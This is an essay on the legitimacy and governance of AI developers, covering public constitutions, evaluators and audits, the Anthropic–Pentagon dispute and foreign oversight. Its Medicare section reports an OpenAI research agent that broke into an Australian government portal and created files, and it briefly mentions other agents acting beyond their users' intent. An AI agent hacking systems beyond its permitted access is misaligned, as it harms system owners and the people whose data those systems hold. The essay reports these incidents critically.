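Even a perfectly obeyed constitution would leave open who had the right to write it. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that a private constitution may make a company's procedures fairer but can't give the company the authority it lacks, because no identifiable political community stands behind the document. He defines legitimacy as the widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. A model could behave very well and still lack it. Abiri compares AI companies to social media companies, which gave people new ways to speak but still faced constant disputes about why they should set the rules. He says the court-like procedures of Meta's Oversight Board can justify how Meta moderates posts, but not why Meta should have the power to do so.

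He proposes what he calls public constitutional AI. A legislature, an agency or an industry body supervised by a regulator would adopt the rules in public, give its reasons for them and revise them through a public procedure. Panels of ordinary citizens could help draft the rules, and the developer would then train its model on them.

This would answer a complaint that Anthropic cannot answer through careful drafting. But Abiri's standard is what people believe, and people can be wrong about power. He cites research which found that people in China were more accepting even of online censorship when it took an orderly legal form. He uses it to show that visible rules help, and he warns that companies may stage consultations that change nothing. Shklar wanted citizens to stay suspicious and would have drawn a harsher lesson from the research.

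His proposal would also give officials a say in what a model tells a billion people, and a government has more reason than anyone to weaken a clause about illegitimate seizures of power. It might be safer for a legislature to set a few minimum rules, such as a ban on models helping anyone overturn an election, and leave the rest of each constitution to its developer. Anyone who disliked one company's values could still use another's model.

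### Letting outsiders check

In September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would match Amodei's promise of permanent access for outside evaluators. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will admit the evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Slowing down would be harder for it than admitting evaluators, which is fairly easy.

Outside monitoring would still be an improvement. Outsiders learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigate its agents' behaviour and publish a report in August 2026. That was a single investigation after an accident, and a permanent evaluator might have seen the message board in May. But a company that grants access can also withdraw it, and an evaluator who hopes to stay may soften its criticism. The pledges would be much stronger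 as contracts that ran for several years, let the evaluators publish without permission, and allowed them to warn a regulator about an immediate danger.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord on the most advanced AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. He could make trouble for a company that broke it, but he could do the same to one that kept it and displeased him. That kind of discretionary power would not have reassured North and Weingast's lenders, who wanted a parliament and independent judges.

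State law provides firmer enforcement, though not always heavier penalties. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter, though bad publicity might cost it more, and one careless decision could involve several violations. No fine would be large enough for the worst accidents, and damages might not be either. International Business Times Australia, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic told investors the harm from a catastrophic incident could be too great to insure. That weakens the case for relying on compulsory insurance and strengthens the case for inspecting dangerous systems beforehand.

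Audit laws, such as Illinois's SB 315, take that approach. A company can revoke an evaluator's access after a bad result, but it can't cancel an audit required by statute. Much then depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. A public body could assign auditors to developers and collect the fees, so an auditor wouldn't lose business by finding a problem.

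An audit is also only as strict as the rules the auditor applies. Under SB 53, a developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could drop a pledge to pause, explain that competitors were moving ahead, and still comply with the law. The auditor would then check it against the weaker promise. If legislators want developers to keep a particular safety commitment when it becomes expensive, they will have to write that commitment into the law.

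## What happens when AI companies and security agencies depend on each other?

A safety commitment written into law still needs a government willing to enforce it, and that government may be one of the developer's customers. Armies and intelligence agencies want the best models for analysing intelligence, planning operations and finding flaws in an enemy's software. Developers want the contracts, and often the goodwill of the officials who award them.

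Officials can use a company to do what the law forbids them to do themselves. A company can gain influence over a government that would struggle without it. And officials can punish a company that refuses to cooperate. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 raised all three dangers.

### Getting a company to do it

In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week's worth of someone's location records from his phone company. Three years later the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone location data from commercial brokers and didn't think it needed a warrant. Working out from such data who attends a particular mosque or visits a psychiatrist might once have taken a team of analysts weeks, but a capable model could do it for millions of people. The exceptions to the state action doctrine probably wouldn't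 help those people sue the seller, because the exceptions seldom cover an ordinary sale.

Officials can also use companies to silence people. The National Rifle Association (NRA) claimed that after a school shooting in 2018, New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in their other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court let the NRA's lawsuit proceed. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not coerce others in order to punish or suppress its views. Conduct is coercive if, in context, it could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action for that purpose. Judges consider the official's power, words and tone, and whether the people she addressed felt threatened.

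The NRA knew whom Vullo had spoken to, but most people affected by such pressure lack that kind of information, as *Murthy v. Missouri* showed a few weeks later. Two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid and elections. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs couldn't bring the case because they hadn't shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had probably caused the removal of their posts, or would do so again. It therefore didn't decide whether the pressure was lawful.

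Such a case would be even harder to prove about a chatbot. Suppose a White House aide phones a developer to complain about how its model describes a bombing, and a month later the model's answers become vaguer. People can tell when their posts disappear from a social network, but someone who asks a chatbot about the bombing has probably never seen the earlier answer. The developer may also have changed the answer for its own reasons.

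### When an army needs the software

A government can depend on a supplier even if it owns all the hardware. In November 2026 Poland agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for Maven, battlefield software from the American company Palantir. Poland's defence minister said his country would keep the servers, the data and "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* objects that keeping these doesn't settle who writes and updates the software, or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave in the third year. Palantir isn't a frontier developer, but an army that plans its operations with one developer's model depends on that developer in the same way.

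Like the investors in Lindblom's argument, the supplier doesn't have to threaten anyone, because a minister considering a fine already knows that her army can't do without the supplier next month.

In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), the legal scholar Julie Cohen follows the political scientist Jeffrey Winters in linking oligarchy to extreme wealth that its owners use to gain and protect lasting personal advantage. She thinks this describes the few men who dominate the largest technology companies. Cohen argues that they don't want power to be dispersed, even though many of them call for less government. In her view, they need a strong and wealthy state because they make money from it, and they are trying to rebuild it to suit them better. One of her examples is the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led in 2025 while his companies held large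 government contracts.

Cohen's account helps explain how a company can campaign against regulation while asking for government contracts and subsidies. This is hard to explain on the classical liberal view that business and government have opposing interests. In a review for Jotwell, Ignacio Cofone concludes that technical measures such as model evaluations can't substitute for confronting private control of essential infrastructure. He is right that evaluating a model doesn't change who owns it, but an evaluation might still prevent an accident.

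The idea that technology companies already run the state also fits some companies better than others. In 2026 the US government tried to cut one of the richest AI developers off from a large part of its market, which is hard to reconcile with that idea, though other companies may have closer allies in government.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

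Much of what the public knows about the dispute that followed comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

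In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei thought that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons by itself. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

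Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law under which the president can direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are difficult to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential to the department.

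Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company that did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant that a firm that sold boots to the army couldn't use Claude to answer its customers' emails. Hegseth was publicly using other companies' fear of the government against Anthropic, which is roughly what the NRA accused Vullo of doing to it in private.

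On 2 March Emil Michael, one of Hegseth's under secretaries, wrote a memo calling Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. The next day Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, as Thubron explains in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. It won in California and lost in Washington.

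In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit that description. The government had dropped its main allegation, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude while the military was using it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that Hegseth and Trump had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

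On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The court applied a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude, in this sense, when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

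Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the majority relied on. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had suggested that a military operation would break its terms of use. Lin seems to have considered the same incidents and given them little weight. In her account, the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also assured the Pentagon that his company didn't object to the operation.

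Katsas had a better argument about the future. At the hearing in May, he said the AI the Pentagon would need in three months would be totally different from the current version, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic can't alter a model already running on military systems, but it trains each new one, so the Pentagon would have to trust the company again every time. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version first. Tests should catch a model that often refuses orders, but they might miss one that refuses only in a rare battle situation.

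The judges also disagreed about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's reasoning. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. They designated the company a supply chain risk only when he turned down the contract term, so Katsas concluded that the refusal, not the advocacy, was the cause.

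His timeline is good evidence about why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but much weaker evidence about why Hegseth tried to stop the boot company from using it too. If the Pentagon needed only a model without restrictions, it could have bought one and left Anthropic's other customers alone. Lin was judging the wider ban and Katsas the narrower one, which may explain some of their disagreement, but they also interpreted the same officials' words very differently.

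Henderson thought the 2018 law didn't cover Anthropic, so she didn't reach the free speech question. In her view, Congress wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

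For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures, so other federal agencies can use Claude and the boot company can go back to using it for emails. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

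### Should Anthropic's good motives count?

The court's majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Montesquieu, Madison and Shklar did not rely on rulers' good intentions, and a court that declines to take Anthropic's decency into account treats the company in much the same way. If a software restriction shuts down an air defence system during an attack, the soldiers it was protecting are in equal danger whether the programmer was a saboteur or a pacifist. A liberal who wants outside checks on developers, however decent their leaders are, can't object to the court's approach.

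But Anthropic's openness should have counted for more, whatever its motives. It had put its two limits in a contract and defended them in months of emails. A buyer who knows about a limit can use a different product for that task, but he gets no warning of a fault planted by a foreign spy. If the law treats both the disclosed limit and the hidden fault as manipulation, a supplier gains nothing by being honest about what its product won't do.

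The majority's reading could also apply to many other companies. For example, a manufacturer that programs its drones to stay away from airports has deliberately limited what they can do, and an army might want to fly one near an airport. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may turn a law aimed at compromised suppliers into one that officials can use against any American company whose restrictions get in their way.

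The majority was also much more trusting of Hegseth. It deferred to his judgement on national security and treated his insults as mere rhetoric. It excused his failure to give Anthropic the advance notice the law requires, reasoning that this had not affected the outcome. Judges know less about war than the Pentagon does, so some deference is sensible. But anyone who disregards Anthropic's good intentions should disregard Hegseth's too, and ask what a less scrupulous secretary could do with the power to call an uncooperative supplier a security threat.

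### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is the best argument for the government's side. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or refuse to fund it, whereas Amodei admits that nobody elected him.

Letting AI companies limit military use of their models could also cause practical problems. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company, in real time, to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic has said that it never tried to restrict particular operations. But if Michael's account is right, an officer might have to wait for an executive in San Francisco to answer the phone while a missile was on its way. An army with a dozen suppliers might need permission from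 all of them. The next company to refuse might also have worse reasons than Anthropic's. For instance, a developer with a large business in China might forbid the use of its model to defend Taiwan.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company supplying something essential and then keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

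But a free society also lets people refuse to sell things for purposes they think are wrong. In 2016 Pfizer restricted sales of its drugs so that prisons couldn't use them in lethal injections. Elected legislatures had authorised those executions, and officials in some states were angry. But Pfizer hadn't taken control of criminal justice, and the states looked for other drugs and methods.

The word "lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers often decide what it covers, sometimes in secret. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers privately advised the CIA that it could legally waterboard a prisoner. AI surveillance raises the same concern, since much of the relevant law is older than the technology. A company that refuses to help plays the same role as a soldier or clerk who won't carry out an order, but few companies will refuse if they can lose customers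 unconnected to the government by doing so.

The two positions are mostly compatible. Officials can decide what the army does, a company can decide whether to sell to it, and if they can't agree, the army can buy from someone else. Lin and Amodei both accepted this. This arrangement fails when no other company sells anything as good. If the need were urgent enough, the government could use a law such as the Defense Production Act, which would require it to admit that it's compelling a company it needs. That would be more honest than labelling the company a threat, though a liberal should find it more disturbing to force engineers to build a surveillance tool than to force a mill to roll steel.

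In this case the Pentagon had alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised Amodei's concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. Sam Altman said the agreement included OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". Outsiders can't easily tell who was right. But in January Hegseth had ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, so a promise to OpenAI may add little to what the law already required.

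Competition therefore kept the Pentagon from depending on Anthropic, but it also meant Anthropic's refusal alone couldn't prevent the uses it objected to. Some employees of its rivals evidently saw this. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, who signed in their personal capacities. If enough of them refused to work on a surveillance system, their employers would find it harder to replace Anthropic.

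### When neither checks the other

Liberals should worry more about an AI developer and a government that cooperate than about a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. That dispute was public, and judges made officials explain themselves.

Suppose a developer gives a defence ministry everything it asks for. The developer's AI agents break into a hospital's computers, and a safety regulator opens an investigation. The ministry tells the regulator that the details are secret because the same model helps to run the country's air defences. The developer also helps the ministry search location data the ministry has bought, and doesn't ask why it is looking for people who attended a protest. The hospital can't get the evidence it needs to sue. The protesters don't know that anyone is watching them, and even if they suspected it, they would have trouble proving standing, as the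 plaintiffs in *Murthy* did.

People can usually turn to the state when a company mistreats them, and a company may protect them from the state by refusing to hand over their messages. In this example, they lose both kinds of help at once. The partnership also combines the ministry's soldiers, secrecy and tax revenue with the developer's product, which people use for their work, their health and their private worries. In Levy's worst case, a group's leaders capture the state's power, but the same result is possible without capture if each side has good reason to keep the other happy.

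On 4 October 2026, days after the White House accord, Trump named Jay Clayton, identified in Gizmodo's headline as the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton is a reasonable choice if the main danger is foreign spies stealing American models. But if the Force is meant to supervise developers, he will be supervising companies whose help his own agencies want, and much of what those agencies do is secret.

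Banner and Backbone reports that in November Trump also ordered federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks them for information about their government work. The order makes it harder for a senator to learn something the White House would prefer to hide, and the developers that work for the government are the companies she most needs to ask. However, an administration may want to know what its contractors are disclosing, especially about classified projects.

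Congress could settle part of the argument between Hegseth and Amodei by passing laws on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. Elected officials would then decide, as Hegseth wanted, and the rules would be written with the technology in mind, as Amodei wanted. Congress could require agencies to get a warrant before buying data that they would need a warrant to demand. It could also limit the supply chain laws to hidden or hostile interference. An agency that disliked a supplier's published terms could then stop buying from it but couldn't call it a saboteur.

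Quiet pressure needs a different remedy. Officials who ask a developer to change what its model says could be required to record and publish the request, or to show it to a court or a congressional committee if it is secret. The people who decide whether a model is safe should not work for the agencies that want to use it. An engineer with a security clearance who sees her company and an agency breaking the law together needs to be able to report it to someone independent of both. She can't safely take classified information to a newspaper, and her managers and the agency's officials would be the people she was reporting.

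## What say do people abroad have over the AI companies that affect them?

Congress answers to American voters, but most of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users must live outside the United States, since they outnumber its population by more than three to one. Much of the world has dealt with powerful foreign companies before. The best-known example is the East India Company, a London trading business that came to rule a large part of India.

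### How a trading company came to collect taxes

On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I gave the East India Company, a group of merchants, the exclusive English right to trade in the Indian Ocean region. The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, which compares the Company with today's technology firms, notes that it gained the right to mint coins 77 years later. The Company fortified its trading posts and hired soldiers, and in 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, where about 20 million people lived. It could then use Indians' taxes to buy Indian goods for export.

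The Jackpot suggests that few people at the time noticed this transfer of power. But Parliament was looking into the Company's affairs by 1767, and two of the Company's best critics wrote while it was still expanding.

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith called government by an exclusive company of merchants perhaps "the worst of all governments for any country whatever". A ruler normally gains when his country gets richer, but a merchant wants to buy its goods cheaply and keep other buyers out. Smith had heard of East India Company officials who made peasants plough up poppy fields and sow grain, claiming to prevent a famine when they really wanted a better price for opium they had in stock. Most officials also hoped to make a fortune and go home, and would not care if an earthquake swallowed the country after they left. Smith blamed the system rather than the officials' character,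 and thought their loudest critics would probably have behaved no better.

Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament, attacked the East India Company in a speech of December 1783. Its defenders said Parliament could not interfere with rights granted by charter. Burke answered that Magna Carta was a charter to restrain power, while the Company's was one "to establish monopoly, and to create power". He thought anyone with power over other people holds it in trust for their benefit and must account for its use. Since the Company's trust came from Parliament, he wanted it to answer to Parliament.

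That happened fully only after the Indian rebellion of 1857. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a professor of law in Singapore, describes how an Act of 1858 transferred the Company's territories, armies and administration to the Crown, under a minister answerable to Parliament. He thinks states could conceivably take over AI companies in the same way if those companies became essential to national security or economic stability, though he sees no appetite for it now. But Indians couldn't vote for the Parliament that took charge of them. Nationalising OpenAI would likewise make it answerable to Americans, which would do very little for a user in Kenya.

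The comparison between the Company and AI developers fails in the most important respects, because a developer governs no territory, commands no army and collects no taxes. The Company kept collecting taxes through the Bengal famine of 1769–70, which may have killed millions of people. No AI company has had that kind of control over people's access to food. Chesterman grants that today's technology companies lack the East India Company's economic and military power, but thinks their global cultural and political influence is arguably greater. That influence is hard to measure, and it is much milder than taxation backed by soldiers. Smith's point about distance applies better to AI developers. If a developer in San Francisco makes a mistake that hurts people in Nairobi, its managers, shareholders and legislators will feel few of the effects.

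### Affected by a decision, or subject to it

Political theorists have two main principles for deciding who should have a say. The all-affected principle, which Robert Dahl discussed in *After the Revolution?* (1970), holds that everyone affected by a government's decisions should be able to take part in making them. The all-subjected principle gives that right to the people who have to live by the rules. Nancy Fraser defended a version of this principle in *Scales of Justice* (2008) and applied it to international bodies as well as states, so a theorist could also try applying it to a company.

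A student in Nairobi who uses ChatGPT has two grounds for claiming a say in OpenAI's decisions. She has to follow the company's rules or lose her account, and its decisions affect what she can learn from the model. Her claim is modest as long as she can switch to another service.

The position of data labellers is less clear. In January 2023 *Time* reported that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, had paid workers in Kenya about $1.32 to $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that a filter could be trained to recognise them. The workers took their orders from Sama, so the all-subjected principle most obviously entitles them to a say in how Sama treats them. It gives them a claim on OpenAI only if writing a contractor's instructions counts as ruling the contractor's staff. The all-affected principle more easily gives them a claim on OpenAI, because OpenAI chose the material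 they had to read all day.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a clinic's computers and exposes a patient's records. The patient has never used the developer's products or been subject to its rules, so the all-subjected principle gives her no say, even though she may have suffered more than the student or the worker.

The all-affected principle includes too many people, despite what seems a strong reason to prefer it. Nozick pointed out that when four men propose to the same woman, her answer greatly affects all of them, but nobody thinks they should get a vote. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that nobody can list the affected people in advance, because who is affected depends on what the decision-makers might decide. He concluded that, taken seriously, the principle would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. A developer that changes its prices affects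 rival companies, teachers and the owners of power stations, who can't all sit on its board.

However, people can have a say without having a vote. The student needs notice and an appeal if she loses her account. The patient needs a prompt warning, compensation, and laws that make such a break-in less likely. The labeller needs a court that will hear his case. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal let content moderators employed through a contractor pursue their case against Meta in Kenya, though Meta had argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company.

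In practice, then, most people abroad rely on their own legislatures and courts. How much those can do depends partly on how rich and well organised the country is. Australia is both, and in 2026 it had to find out how much its own legislature and courts could do.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an unreleased OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

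OpenAI later told the government that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface without a password. The agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The portal holds aggregate figures, and ministers called the practical effects minor. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, initially described the agent's dealings with other Australian sites as "entirely normal". That description is hard to reconcile with the emails about the health institute.

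OpenAI's handling of the breach was worse than the breach. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing billions of earlier runs after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and about four weeks after recording it, in an email sent at 2.42 a.m. to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Marles had met Sam Altman about a week earlier, but the government did not learn of the breach then, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

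Australians had to wait for their own officials after waiting for OpenAI. The agency that runs Medicare first looked at the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and took the portal offline on 15 September. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, learned of the breach on 19 September. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Albanese told the public later that month.

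### The hearing and what followed

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began his appearance before a parliamentary committee in Sydney with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to come, and an Australian committee has no practical way to compel someone in California to appear. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He also said its staff had contacted technical people because they saw the breach as a technical matter, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

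He admitted that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about agents that did things their users had not intended, and was spending over $500,000 a day to search its own records for more cases. Nobody else has those records, so a government that wants to know whether an agent has visited its websites may have to ask OpenAI.

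The hearing still achieved something. OpenAI said it would now notify people before it fully understood an incident, and it had told the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another breach. Kwon also supported a legal duty to report.

Australia then began to turn these promises into law. On 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese to recommend placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies. On 10 November he announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but hasn't published it in full, apparently for national security reasons.

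Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one recommendation to consider a new criminal offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent that. This would address the difficulty that nobody at OpenAI meant to break into anything. HeadTopics says the agent broke no existing law, but also that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has therefore decided whether the agent broke the law, and Albanese avoided the question when reporters asked.

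The committee's final report contained 46 recommendations. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, explains that evaluators would get "employee-like access" to developers' systems. Companies that train their models overseas could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. An AI agent can reach an Australian website from a computer anywhere, so a rule that covered only training in Australia would miss much of the danger.

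None of this is law yet, but the government plans to legislate in 2027. Australia will probably end up with a real say. But its influence began when OpenAI chose to inform it, and some of the other organisations on OpenAI's list may be in countries that Kwon would not visit.

### Decisions made in America

People abroad can also lose access to a model through decisions they had no part in, some of them made by the companies themselves. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, Russia or Iran. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported places such as China, wherever they operate. An engineering firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent would therefore be unable to use Claude, even if Singapore's government objected. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence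 agencies. That worry is reasonable, though ownership is a crude way to identify which firms pose a risk.

The US government can overrule the companies. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before it let any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, then its most capable models. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. It couldn't sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

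The Commerce Department imposed the export controls after an Amazon researcher reported a way around Fable's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic considered the problem narrow. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and four days later it withdrew the controls, 18 days after imposing them (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reproduces part of the letter). Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

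The harm abroad was probably small. Fable had been public for only a few days, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic's older models stayed available. If the flaw was as serious as officials feared, people abroad were also safer while the models were off. But a hospital in Nairobi that had rebuilt its records around Fable would have lost it without warning, because of a letter it could not read. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary rulemaking, in which officials publish a proposal and the people it affects can comment. Unlike users abroad, Americans who lost Fable could at least complain to their member of Congress.

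The June order also complicates Chesterman's account of who has power over AI. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (January 2026), he suggested that the most important divide may be between public and private, not East and West or North and South. As evidence, he cited the shift of AI research out of publicly funded universities, where it largely began. By 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked. He also described how users who want companies restrained have no leverage over them, while the companies have no interest in using their own leverage to restrain themselves. In Kenya, though, the power that public institutions have lost has gone partly to American companies and partly to the American government.

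In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) reviews a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, complains that it uses the word "we" more than 400 times, and asks who "we" are. States can still control markets, infrastructure and chips, but a few companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. Even the US government's control is unsteady. The Biden administration restricted exports of some models' weights in January 2025, and its successor declined to enforce the rule. Most countries are barely involved. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that seven rich states had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives and that a hundred others had joined none.

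Chesterman's best example of the problem is the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In it, states committed to making their own digital laws comply with human rights law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. A state can't easily bind a foreign company by signing a declaration with other states, so it needs to have something the company wants.

### What a host country gets

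Developers want land, electricity and permission to build, among other things. In March 2026 Australia said it would expect large AI data centres to underwrite new power supplies for themselves, Computer Weekly reports. The parliamentary committee later suggested that big projects might have to reserve some computing capacity for public use. In its October letter, it had also asked that developers give Australian security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in the country, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

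Early access might help the agencies protect websites like the Medicare portal, but it first benefits officials who may also want to use the models. Reserved computing power would spread the benefit more widely. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* criticises the committee for not saying how to deliver or pay for it, and proposes a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators.

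Hosting a data centre doesn't give a country control over the models that run in it. The government can cut off the electricity, but it can't see how a developer trained its model or make the developer keep supplying the newest one. The United States may also attach conditions to the chips. Even the United Arab Emirates, a rich country, had to bargain with both a foreign company and a foreign government over the huge data centre project that OpenAI announced there in May 2025. The Emirates needed American approval to import advanced chips and also agreed to invest in data centres in the United States.

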